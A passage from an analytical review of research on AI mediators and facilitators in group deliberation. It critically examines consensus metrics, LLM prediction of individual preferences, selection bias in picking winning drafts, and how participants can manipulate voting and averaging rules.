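To measure consensus, GPT-4.1 reads each message and notes the speaker's position on every issue mentioned. It then scores the agreement between each pair of parties from 0 to 1, and the program averages the scores. The change in consensus is

(average over the last ten turns) − (average over the first ten turns)

The table gives this change in percentage points for four kinds of parties. Competing parties hold firm positions, avoiding parties put off the contentious issues, accommodating parties are willing to give way, and the fourth kind has no assigned style.

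| Parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No assigned style | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where the social mediator beats the generic one by 3.6 points, and conclude that the social mediator helps most in hard conflicts and adds little when the parties are already cooperative. But compared with no mediator, it adds just under 4 points with both competing and accommodating parties. With avoiding parties, both mediators do worse than none, perhaps because they interrupt parties who are making progress on the easy issues. Averaged over the four rows, consensus rises by 13.6 points without a mediator, 13.1 with the generic one and 14.5 with the social one. Each figure in the table comes from 30 conversations,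 so differences of a point or two could be chance.

The social mediator also reacts faster to drops in consensus. With competing parties, it speaks 3.7 turns after a drop, compared with 16 for the generic mediator. (The paper prints these numbers as seconds but defines them as turns.) The faster reaction may have little to do with detecting these drops, because the social mediator's prompt recommends speaking every five to seven turns. A mediator that simply spoke every sixth turn would speak an average of 3.5 turns after a drop.

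GPT-4.1 rated how well each intervention dealt with the parties' problems, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether consensus then began to rise faster. Consensus often fell right after a highly rated intervention. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties reject even good advice, and that a good mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open. In the cooperative, for example, a question about the music would probably start a new argument before it led to a solution.

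The consensus score can also rise when parties become friendlier without settling anything, because it averages five aspects of agreement and only one of them is whether the parties accept the proposed terms. The others are shared goals, a common understanding of the problem, a cooperative tone and a similar way of making decisions. Three annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 in 91% of cases about which of two excerpts showed more consensus, but ProMediate doesn't record whether the parties would sign a final deal.

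### Simulated disputants who can say no

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, ask simulated parties whether they accept a proposed settlement. Their system, AgentMediation, simulates 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. In one, Sun had sold Gong the right to use a publicly managed flat in 2009, but a dispute delayed the transfer, and in 2023 the local government stopped such transfers. Sun sued to get the flat back. The real mediators proposed a reference price of 20,000 yuan per square metre, about three times what Gong had paid, and both parties accepted a refund on that basis.

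In the simulation, DeepSeek-V3 plays both the mediator and the parties. The parties state their claims, the mediator receives the facts and drafts a solution, and they bargain over it for up to five rounds. The mediator then writes a final proposal. Each party is told to reflect on its true interests and then answers "accept", "reject" or "undecided". A mediation counts as successful only if every party accepts.

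Each party also rates its satisfaction on five levels, which Chen and colleagues convert to a scale from 0 to 100, where "medium" is 50 and "high" is 75. They repeat the simulation with different instructions for how the parties should behave.

| Parties' strategy | Success, one party | Satisfaction, one party | Success, all parties | Satisfaction, all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 93% | 57.71 | 99% | 61.10 |
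| Compromising | 95% | 55.72 | 99% | 58.67 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 54.21 | 97% | 53.35 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 49.63 | 37% | 44.73 |
| Competing | 29% | 43.20 | 11% | 35.00 |

When the simulated parties had no assigned strategy, 82% of the mediations succeeded and average satisfaction was 54.77, only a little better than "medium". When one party competed, the success rate fell to 29%.

When all the parties were accommodating, 97% of the mediations succeeded, but they were slightly less satisfied than parties without a strategy. Chen and colleagues interpret this as surface-level consensus, in which people agree to keep the peace but remain dissatisfied. This is plausible, but the difference is only 1.4 points, and it reversed when they repeated the experiment with another model, GLM-4-Plus (68.0 for accommodating parties against 66.9 for parties without a strategy).

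Satisfaction is also the least reliable measure Chen and colleagues used. They had legal experts score satisfaction in 50 cases and compared the experts' majority verdict with DeepSeek's. Agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other about as much (0.34).

A more basic limitation is that every simulation has a mediator, so the results don't show how many disputes the parties would have settled on their own. The mediator's early draft does seem to help, since removing the stage in which it drafts a first solution lowered success from 92% to 84% in a sample of 100 cases. The final question also doesn't mention going to court as the alternative, so a party could reject a proposal that is better for it than a lawsuit.

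### Strangers dividing money among charities

A Google DeepMind experiment compared groups of three real people with and without a program in the discussion (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*). Each group divided a donation among charities. Unlike participants in the Habermas Machine trials, group members talked to each other, in a text chat.

Each group played three rounds, each with a different facilitator or, in some rounds, none. In each round, members first privately divided money among three charities, drawn from a list of nine that included a women's fund, a rainforest group and aid for Sudan. The group then chatted for five minutes, and each member privately divided the money again. The donations were real and totaled $7,200. Groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went, so everyone had a reason to agree.

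The study measures consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − D₀/Dₑ

D₀ is the average squared difference between the amounts that members give the same charity. Dₑ is the same average over all pairs of amounts, whichever charity they are for. Parisi and colleagues convert α to a score with the formula (300α + 100)/4 and limit it to the range from 0 to 100, with identical allocations scoring 100.

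Disagreement lowers the score much more when group members want nearly equal shares. A group scores 33 if two members choose 40/30/30 and the third chooses 30/40/30, but 97 if two choose 100/0/0 and the third chooses 80/20/0, although the second group's members are further apart in money. Ranking the conditions in the second study by the change in plain distance between the allocations still gives the same order.

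The first study, with 204 people, compared three models given the same short prompt, which told them to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some rounds it summarised the discussion. In others it followed a list of principles and was supposed to speak only if it detected a problem, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons. The remaining rounds had no facilitator.

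| Study | Facilitator | Consensus before | Consensus after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 mini | 50.2 | 67.5 | +17.3 |
| 1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.9 | 71.8 | +27.9 |
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2 | 70.5 | +26.2 |
| 2 | None | 51.8 | 80.7 | +28.9 |
| 2 | Gemini, summaries | 50.4 | 82.2 | +31.8 |
| 2 | Gemini, principles | 51.1 | 77.5 | +26.4 |

Five minutes of ordinary conversation raised consensus by 28.9 points. Summaries raised that gain by 2.9 points and the principles lowered it by 2.5, but neither difference is statistically significant. Parisi and colleagues write that the effects of facilitation were consistently positive, which is inconsistent with the last row. The first study had no rounds without a facilitator, so its numbers are only loosely comparable with the 28.9.

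The groups without a facilitator had little room to improve, because in at least half of their discussions all three members ended with exactly the same allocation. The principles may even have slowed some groups down. The problem the facilitator reported most often was agreement that came too quickly or without reasons, and it usually responded by checking whether the members really agreed. That might produce a better-considered decision, but the consensus score doesn't measure how well considered a decision is.

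Whether the facilitator proposed allocations depended on the prompt. In the second study, the summarising facilitator was told not to suggest any, and the principles-based one was told not to introduce its own ideas. The first study had no such restriction. In one chat, GPT-5 mini offered three ready-made splits before any member had named one. It then averaged the members' answers and asked them to accept the result. The members kept changing their numbers, and it kept recalculating the average until time ran out. It never found out why one member wanted to give the rainforest nothing.

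The models in the first study also wrote a lot. In a typical five-minute chat, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words, while the three people wrote 100 in total. Haiku wrote less than half as much as the other two models. Its groups had the largest rise in consensus, but participants liked it least.

### What the participants thought

Parisi and colleagues report that participants in the second study clearly preferred having a facilitator. Those who favoured the summaries praised their structure, and those who favoured the principles liked the questions. Many also said the facilitator made sure everyone was heard. But messages were as unevenly distributed among the members as before, and right after each round, participants felt no more heard with a facilitator (4.4 out of 5) than without one (4.5).

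The preference for a facilitator may be weaker than it looks. Participants chose among three conditions, two of which had a facilitator. Those who preferred no facilitator cited how well the group agreed 239 times, by Parisi and colleagues' count. If each mention came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred no facilitator, which is about what random choice would produce.

People who cared more about the result were more likely to want a facilitator, so demand might be greater in a serious dispute. The most common complaint about the summaries was that they interrupted too often. The facilitators also affected where the money went. With the principles-based one, the women's fund's share was 5.5 percentage points lower than without a facilitator.

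### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The charity groups had little to disagree about, whereas *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that took place during a war. From April to July 2024, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations. More than 100 peacebuilders took part in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

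The language model never spoke in the discussions. It worked between them, in a process with four steps:

1. Participants anonymously answer questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. A program estimates the votes they didn't have time to cast.
2. The program picks answers that appeal across the divisions. One way it does this is to score each answer by its approval in the group that likes it least, which resembles egalitarian welfare with groups in place of individuals.
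3. A GPT-4 model extracts the separate ideas from these answers and rewrites each as a short statement, keeping the participants' own phrases where possible. Native speakers correct the statements, and representatives of all sides review them.
4. Everyone votes on the final statements, with no estimated votes.

Each group first went through the process alone. Participants named red lines, things they would not do themselves or accept from the other side. One red line of the Israeli Jews was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed it, some worried that it would prevent anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. The people in the room resolved this themselves, agreeing that calling the attack morally right would cross the line but explaining its causes would not.

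About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. The table gives the resulting statements, slightly shortened. The approval figure is from the group that approved of the statement least, and the rank is the statement's place in its list of five when the three groups are weighted equally.

| Statement | Lowest approval | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| *To world leaders* | | |
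| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 |
| Include civil society and NGOs in peacebuilding talks | 94% | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| *To residents of the region* | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
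| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

Konya and colleagues don't publish each group's approval separately, because someone could use the differences to stir up division. At least 84% of every group approved every statement. The statement with the lowest approval, about occupation and settlements, is among the most specific, and participants ranked it second in importance on its list. If the process had kept only statements above 90%, it would have excluded this one but kept the appeal to human dignity. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for broad agreement favours vague statements over concrete ones.

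The choice of participants explains much of the approval. They volunteered for a dialogue across the border in the middle of a war, which many of their neighbours would not have done. The demand that world leaders include civil society and NGOs is an especially clear example, since it would include people like the participants. The results therefore don't show how many Israelis or Palestinians would approve these statements, as Konya and colleagues stress. They also published only some of the results, including joint statements meant for the public, so the paper doesn't show how often the groups failed to agree.

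Still, the peacebuilders could have failed to agree. In early 2024, many doubted that a joint dialogue could work. The model mainly made drafting faster. Konya and colleagues say that it cut a job that can take months in politically sensitive settings to a few hours, which made four rounds of dialogue practical. However, the statements express common ground, and most of them demand action from someone else. The participants didn't have to give up one thing to get another or live under a rule they had agreed to.

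### Real people against a simulated opponent

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. The buyer wants a refund, each side has posted a bad review of the other, and both may want an apology. The disputes had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator. When the mediator was an AI, GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 10 after each message whether to step in. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message.

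Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues, and the AI buyer's points were fixed. Sellers gave an average of 30 points to getting the buyer's bad review removed, while keeping it was worth 14 to the buyer. Both can gain if the buyer removes the review in return for something it values more, as with the music in the housing cooperative. The AI mediators suggested more such trades than the human ones and were better at reducing negative emotion. They may also have helped the two sides gain more when their priorities differed, but that result was only marginally significant.

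Both kinds of mediator could see each side's points, which people in real disputes rarely disclose. A program can apparently learn some of this information by talking to people beforehand. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a system that prepares people for a negotiation predicted their preferences with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators.

Researchers can make simulated parties as stubborn as an experiment requires and run the same conflict many times with different mediators. Real opponents with something to lose are much harder to study this way, and none of these studies compares how they fare with and without a mediator. But a simulated party's stubbornness depends on the model used. When Chen and colleagues let competing parties change strategy during the talks, the success rate rose from 18% to 44% with GLM-4-Plus, but only from 8% to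 9% with DeepSeek-V3. A mediator that looks effective when one model simulates the parties might therefore fail when another model does.

Real people also react to things that a list of preferences leaves out. In one dispute that Hale and Gratch reproduce, a human mediator suggested a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed but wanted an apology. The buyer was willing to return the jersey but refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller replied, "I don't negotiate with customers like this", and the buyer walked away, although the two had already agreed on the refund.

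## Whether predicted approval matches real approval

The buyer and seller in that case had agreed on the refund, so a program that knew only the terms would have predicted a settlement. Most of the mediators described so far rely on predictions like this. The Habermas Machine's reward model selects which drafts people see, and the judge in PoliCon replaces the voters. Several studies have compared such predictions with the choices of the people concerned.

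### Ballots for city projects in Zurich

An early comparison, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. In an experiment, 180 students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 then cast 180 ballots each, following the same instructions.

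When every voter had to pick five projects, Yang and colleagues compared each student's ballot with a simulated one by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. Two ballots with two projects in common score 2/8, or 0.25, and random picks would average about 0.13. GPT-4 scored 0.18 without information about the individual student and 0.30 with a description of the student's district and interests, which is a little over two of the five projects right. Llama 2's score rose from 0.14 to 0.21.

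The descriptions also made the simulated students more self-interested than the real ones. Real students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and the students GPT-4 simulated gave more. A mediator relying on the simulated ballots would underestimate how willing people are to support something for their neighbours' sake.

The group's ranking of the projects was easier to predict. On a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation, GPT-4's ranking agreed with the students' at 0.54 with the descriptions and 0.39 without them. But the models' rankings depended more on how they voted. Across four kinds of ballot, such as approving any number of projects or distributing ten points, the students' group rankings agreed with each other at 0.81 on average, GPT-4's at 0.71 and Llama 2's at 0.45. Reversing the list of projects reshuffled Llama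 2's ranking, and reversing only the ID numbers moved some of GPT-4's least popular projects up. (The students all saw one order, so nobody knows how much it affected them.)

The simulated voters were also too alike. When voters could approve any number of projects, the students approved anywhere from 2 to 24, while GPT-4 mostly stayed close to five. Yang and colleagues could make the ballots more varied by having the model pick its words more randomly, but a mediator can't learn which voter wants what from random variation.

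Both models are obsolete, but newer ones have the same weaknesses. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 the same choices between policies that people in Chile, France and Brazil had made. Swapping the two options changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices. The researchers also placed people and their simulated counterparts on a map of political preferences. In the main comparisons, the variance among the simulated people was at most about a tenth of the variance among the real ones.

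### Policy choices in Brazil

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) got better results by training models on people's choices. The thesis explores whether software agents could vote on many separate proposals on citizens' behalf. Its data come from a website where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the candidates' programmes and included curbing tax evasion and privatising more state-owned companies.

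Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation. Llama 2 was right 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon about 70%.

The main baseline is a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants had chosen one of Lula's proposals over one that wasn't in his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models were right in 65% to 77% of these cases.

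This shows that the models learned more than party loyalty, but they may mostly have learned which proposals are popular. The same 67 proposals appear in the training and test data, and the thesis doesn't compare the models with a program that always picks the more popular proposal. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia made that comparison in Chile. Popularity alone predicted 68% of the choices, while their models, which had no training on such choices, predicted 53% to 61%.

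A mediator can't use popularity in this way, because nobody has voted on a draft it has just written. The lack of votes is the best reason to use a language model, but it also means that accuracy on familiar proposals is weak evidence of accuracy on new drafts.

For the group as a whole, Gudiño-Rosero calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

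where wᵢⱼ is the number of times participants chose proposal i over proposal j. The win rates among a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants, the gain shrank to between 7 and 10 percentage points. So predictions help most when a group has heard from very few of its members.

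This measure (R²) can't detect predictions that are too moderate. Suppose three proposals win 80%, 50% and 20% of their comparisons, and a model predicts 55%, 50% and 45%. R² is 1, a perfect score, although the model underestimates how strongly people dislike the third proposal.

### Five hundred answers about one person

Perhaps the models need to know more about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this with "digital twins", models that each received one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other matters. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies and compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes. Because the questions were new, the test was unusually hard and resembled a mediator's task.

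Accuracy here is 1 minus the difference between the person's answer and the twin's as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers.

| What the model knows about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the answer is random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
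| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins 500 answers made them no more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts, and the correlation remained weak, especially on political questions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues ran most of the tests with GPT-4.1 but also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No setup had a correlation above 0.232.

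Earlier results sounded much better, partly because of how researchers reported them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions again. In an earlier test, the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% after this division, which implies that people were about 82% consistent. If people were similarly consistent in the newer studies, random answers would score 77% on this adjusted measure.

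Another reason is that researchers can calculate the correlation across drafts for each person or across people for each draft. Suppose most people like one draft and dislike another, but a few feel the opposite. A model that predicts the typical rating for everybody ranks the drafts correctly for most people but cannot identify the exceptions. A mediator needs the first ability to choose between drafts and the second to know who will object. The 0.197 measures the second ability, while the 87% that Fish and colleagues report for GPT-4o measures the first. GPT-4o also had an easier task, because participants had explained their views on the same topic.

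*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small gain with newer models and a Dutch panel of people surveyed year after year. GPT-5.4 predicted 48% of answers exactly with no information about the person, and 53% when given the person's background, a summary of their earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. Predictions were worst for people with unusual patterns of answers, who would probably include Eva, the only member of the housing cooperative bothered by the noise.

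### Right totals, wrong minorities

Wrong predictions about individuals can still add up to the right total. Suppose 100 residents vote on a later closing time for their common room, and 20 of them live next to it.

| Residents | Number | Really approve | Predicted to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living elsewhere | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Living next door | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 62 |

The predictor underestimates approval among the 80 by ten people and overestimates it among the 20 by ten. These errors cancel out, so the total is right, but the prediction is wrong for at least 20 people and turns a minority that is 90% opposed into one that is 60% in favour. A model that predicts nearly the same approval rate for everyone will make this kind of mistake. A rule that protects minorities then fails too. Under the proportional veto core, the 18 real opponents could block the draft if they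 all preferred the same set of more than 82% of the drafts to it, whereas the 8 predicted opponents would need a set of more than 92%.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found the same contrast between individuals and totals in real votes. In a budgeting vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, ballots simulated by language models matched people's own only 6% of the time, by a measure based on pairwise comparisons. In US presidential elections, with two options, they matched 85% of the time. The winning projects in the budgeting votes matched much better than the ballots did, about 70% under rules that represent voters proportionally and clearly less under rules that pick the most popular projects. A conventional machine-learning program predicted both ballots and outcomes slightly better than the language models.

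Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. Gudiño-Rosero's six models were all more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without, even after training on balanced samples. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for richer, better educated and politically moderate people. If a model makes the same mistake about most members of a group, asking it about more of them won't cancel the error.

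### Representatives for absent users

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, on which AI representatives deliberate while their users are away. A representative interviews its user and saves what it learns as a free-text profile. At regular intervals it looks for open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It can also propose a group statement. All the representatives then rank the statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner.

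New statements can arrive at any time, and the program places each one in the middle of a representative's ranking until that representative has considered it. An unread statement therefore counts as better than half of the others, although Low and colleagues call this starting position unbiased.

The site had collected 2,404 opinions from 159 representatives in 140 discussions. Opinions written without consulting the user were more alike (average cosine similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview about the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive.

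Representatives with similar opinions will also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave model agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The groups of agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and this consensus wasn't related to whether the groups were right.

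Users of *HABERMOLT* can edit or withdraw anything their representative has written, and a weekly email suggests an action to review. Of 91 users whose representatives had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they approved.

Low and colleagues also examined 12 cases in which users told their representative what was wrong. Some wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted the text to include a second position they also held, and one found the text too hard to understand. Nine cases ended with a saved revision, and in the other three the user gave up. The representatives' instructions probably cause some of these errors, because they require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid words such as "however" and any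 attempt to present both sides.

Low and colleagues compared ten methods of writing the winning statement, using ten discussions. Two language models judged, from each representative's profile and opinion, whether it would prefer a method's statement to one that a model had written in a single step. The site's method won 62% of these comparisons according to GPT-5.4 mini and 93% according to Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap was much wider for a model instructed to be specific, which won 26% according to GPT-5.4 mini and 87% according to Claude Haiku 4.5. Low and colleagues conclude that representatives don't recognise specific statements as their own, but only GPT-5.4 mini's judgments support this. Ratings from users could have settled the matter, but users didn't rate any of the statements.

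### Why the best-looking draft disappoints

Prediction errors get worse when a mediator uses the predictions to pick a winning draft. Suppose it has ten drafts. Nine would really get 60% approval and one would get 70%. The predictor is off by 15 points each time and is as likely to be too high as too low, so its errors average out to zero over many drafts.

If the prediction for the best draft is too high, at 85%, that draft wins. If it is too low, at 55%, the winner will almost certainly be one of the other nine, with a prediction of 75%. So the mediator picks the best draft only about half the time. It also overestimates the winner's approval by 15 points unless all ten predictions are too low, which happens in 1 case out of 1,024.

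Suppose instead that real approval and the prediction errors both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Let σ be the standard deviation of real approval, r the correlation between predicted and real approval, and m the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the average. The winner's expected lead over an average draft is then

predicted lead = mσ/r, real lead = rmσ

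For 16 drafts, m is about 1.77. If σ is 5 percentage points and r is 0.5, the winner should look 17.7 points better than average but really be 4.4 points better. With 1,000 drafts, m is about 3.24, so the winner should look 32.4 points better but really be 8.1 points better. Adding drafts still raises the winner's expected real approval, but the overestimate grows from about 13 points to about 24.

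If the predictor's errors aren't random, generating more drafts can make the result worse. If it overrates long or vague statements, a larger search will find longer or vaguer ones, much as Rafailov and colleagues' summaries got longer and worse when the program searched more widely. A predictor's average error on ordinary drafts is therefore a poor guide to its error on the winning draft, so the winner needs new ratings from people after it is selected.

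### What a sound test needs

The test should use statements that are not in the predictor or its training data and that people have not voted on before. It should also compare the predictor with a second one that receives the statements but no information about the individual people.

The people themselves should then rate both the statement the mediator picked and some that it rejected. If they rate only the winner, nobody can tell whether the predictor rejected a better one.

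One of the options has to be the status quo. A program might correctly predict that Eva prefers half past ten to midnight, even though she would reject both in favour of the present rule. The options should also appear in random order for both people and models.

Researchers should report results for each subgroup and include enough people in each to make those results reliable. An approval rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points with 20 people and about 10 with 100. The subgroups should reflect people's views on the issue as well as their age and gender. Jia and colleagues found that their models were similarly accurate for men and women and across age groups, but did badly for people with unusual answers.

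Finally, the researchers should ask the same people the same questions again after two weeks, to measure how much ratings change by themselves. No predictor's errors can be expected to be much smaller than those changes. The researchers should ask a third time once people have lived with the new rule for some months. Eva might vote for closing at ten with no music after seven, and then find that her neighbours' conversation also keeps her awake.

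## Participants who try to steer the mediator

A city plans to cut its library budget by 10%. Two equally large parties want to raise it instead, Red by 2% and Blue by 8%. A mediator that proposes the midpoint of their stated ideals suggests a 5% raise. If Blue says it wants 12%, the midpoint rises to 7%. Red still accepts, because 7% is 5 points from its ideal and the planned cut is 12 points away. Blue ends up 1 point from its true ideal instead of 3. It could have got exactly 8% by saying 14%.

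Blue's exaggeration is safe only because the status quo is so bad for Red. If the city planned a cut of just 2%, Red would accept 5% but reject 7%, and Blue would lose the compromise by exaggerating.

Red can exaggerate too. Suppose both parties have to name a number from 0% to 10%. Red will say 0% and Blue 10%, which brings the midpoint back to 5%. But they would give the same answers if Blue's ideal were 5%, and Blue would then get everything it wanted, whereas honest answers would give a midpoint of 3.5%. The answers show only which party wants the higher number. Briman and colleagues, whose mediator uses similar averages, assume that it has every participant's true ideal point and leave misreporting to future work.

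### Medians and rankings

The median is harder to manipulate. Suppose a third party, Green, wants 4%, and the mediator proposes the middle of the three numbers, also 4%. If Blue says 12%, or even 100%, the proposal is still 4%. Blue can change it only by naming a number below 4%, which would move the proposal further from what Blue wants. Red has the same problem in the other direction, and Green already gets what it wants.

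Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median gives nobody a reason to lie, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023). This holds if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that everyone has a favourite point on the line and likes points less the further they lie from it on either side. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules that use only people's reported favourite points. He found that if such a rule is efficient, treats everyone alike and gives nobody a reason to lie, it must be a median, sometimes with fixed extra votes added. With only Red and Blue, an extra vote fixed at 5% would keep the proposal at 5% however much Blue exaggerated.

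In the housing cooperative, the average of the five preferred closing times is 10:12 p.m. Eva could bring it down to 9:00 p.m. by claiming to want the room closed at noon. The median is 11:30 p.m., and Eva can't change it by naming an earlier time. But she and Dan both prefer the present rule to closing at 11:30. Taking a second median for the end of the music wouldn't help them, since the other four don't mind the noise. Using medians resists exaggeration, but it wouldn't produce the trade that all five prefer.

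Rankings also limit exaggeration, because nobody can rank a draft higher than first. But members can still gain by misreporting their order of preference. In the earlier example of the Schulze method, four people ranked three drafts P, Q, R; two ranked them Q, R, P; and three ranked them R, P, Q. P won. If the two who like Q best instead submit the ranking R, Q, P, then R beats each of the other drafts by 5 to 4 and wins, so those two get their second choice instead of their last.

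No ordinary voting rule can prevent such cases. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, treats it as a central result. Suppose there are at least three options, any of them can win, and people may rank them in any order. Then every rule that doesn't use chance either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards a false ranking. The median is an exception only because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings.

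Adding chance to a voting rule helps only a little against manipulation. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that such a rule is safe only if it amounts to a lottery over two simple kinds of rule. In the first kind, only one person affects the result, and in the second, only two options can win. Drawing a member at random and adopting her favourite draft is safe, for example, but it isn't much of a compromise. Chooi and colleagues' procedure, which draws voters at random to strike out drafts, is not safe. If everyone likes draft C least, the first voter can strike out the main rival of her favourite and leave C for the next voter to remove.

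These theorems show that people can sometimes gain from a false report, but they may not know when. The two voters who switched to R needed to know roughly how the other seven would vote. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments would find this difficult, because they rank new statements without seeing each other's rankings. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes sincere opinions, and they expect that some people could learn to manipulate it by using it repeatedly. The critiques are one opportunity to do so, because minorities had more weight in the revised statements than in the first ones. A fairly satisfied member might therefore gain by complaining anyway.

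### When colleagues stop reporting what they want

Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, calculate when exaggeration pays in a model of two employees, such as regional managers adjusting their plans. Each manager knows whether her region needs more activity or less. She also privately wants a stronger or a weaker response than headquarters does. An AI assistant knows the overall size of the project, can tell the managers about it, and passes their reports on unchanged. Each manager then chooses her own action, and her loss is

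(1 − γ)(aᵢ − Dᵢ)² + γ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²

where aᵢ is her action, Dᵢ is what she would ideally do, aⱼ is her colleague's action, and γ is the weight on coordination.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and headquarters wants an action equal to the size of the project. A moderate manager wants 1 less than that, and an intense one wants 1 more. A manager wants her colleague to match her, but on average the colleague moves only a sixth of the way towards what she thinks the manager wants.

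If the project's size is 1.1, the moderate manager's ideal is 0.1. An honest report moves her colleague by about 0.02, and pretending to be intense moves her by 0.35, which is too far. Honesty comes closer to 0.1. If the size is 1.5, the moderate manager's ideal is 0.5. Honesty moves the colleague by 0.08 and pretending moves her by 0.42, so pretending is better. The two are equally good at a size of 1.2. In general, managers can report their preferences honestly as long as the expected size is no more than

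(1 + γ)β/h

where β is how far a manager's wishes differ from those of headquarters, and h is how strongly headquarters wants to respond to the project's size. (The formula applies when even moderate managers agree with headquarters about the direction.)

The assistant can therefore get more honest reports by being less precise. In one of Sinchaisri and Wang's examples, the size lies between 1.01 and 1.35. If the size is between about 1.10 and 1.30, the assistant reveals only that range. The managers then expect 1.2, and both kinds of manager report honestly.

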